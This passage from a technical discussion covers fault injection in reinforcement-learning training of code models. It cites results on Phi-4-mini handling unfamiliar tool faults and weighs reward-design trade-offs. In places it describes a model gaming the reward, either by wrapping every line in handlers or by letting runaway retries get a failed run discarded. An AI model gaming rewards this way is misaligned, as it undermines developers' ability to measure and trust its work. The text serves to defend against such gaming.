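A model may learn to handle only the faults it encounters in training. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports this problem in small models that call tools. After reinforcement learning on one kind of silent tool fault, Phi-4-mini made no errors on that fault. On unfamiliar faults, its error rate was 28.7% when it always chose the most likely next word and 59.4% when it sampled its answers at random. Before training, the rate was about 73% with either method.

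So the training helped with unfamiliar faults, but much less than with the familiar one. These models were responding to faults as they worked rather than writing code for later use, but the handlers a model writes could be just as narrow. For example, a model might learn to catch `TimeoutError` because the injector always raises it, even if the real payment library raises a different exception. Developers should keep some kinds of fault out of training and use them only to evaluate the finished model.

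#### Needless code

If the injector can make any line fail, wrapping every line in a handler raises the reward, which could lead to the kind of code Karpathy complained about. Injecting faults only into calls that can really fail, such as those to databases and card processors, removes most of this incentive. A penalty for long code would be riskier, since it could favour solutions that leave out necessary handlers.

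#### Slow runs and time limits

Testing one attempt at `place_order` with the 12 single faults and the 12 refund faults takes 24 extra runs, so a group of eight attempts takes 192. Developers can reduce this to at most 32 by skipping attempts that fail the ordinary tests and testing the rest with four faults chosen at random for each group.

Time limits can also penalise good code. The retry function from the fault-injection tests waits one second after the first timeout and two seconds after the second. If the payment service keeps timing out, these pauses alone take three seconds, so the reward function in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* would stop the run and return 0. A function that retried without pausing could finish in time and score higher. A simulated clock solves this because the program's pauses take up no real time.

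#### Faults in the training environment

Du and colleagues list crashed test environments, missing dependencies and wrongly configured tests among the training system failures that can corrupt rewards. Their system gives zero weight to attempts that fail for such reasons, so that these don't affect the model. It keeps valid attempts that the model didn't finish.

Fault injection makes it harder to tell whether the code or the environment caused a failure, because a real timeout looks the same as an injected one. The injector should therefore record every fault it causes, so that developers can investigate any it didn't cause. They shouldn't automatically discard runs with unrecorded faults, because the code itself may be responsible. For example, code that retries forever can use up the machine's memory, and it would avoid a low reward if the run were discarded. To check, developers can run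 a known correct solution under the same conditions. If it fails too, the environment is probably at fault.
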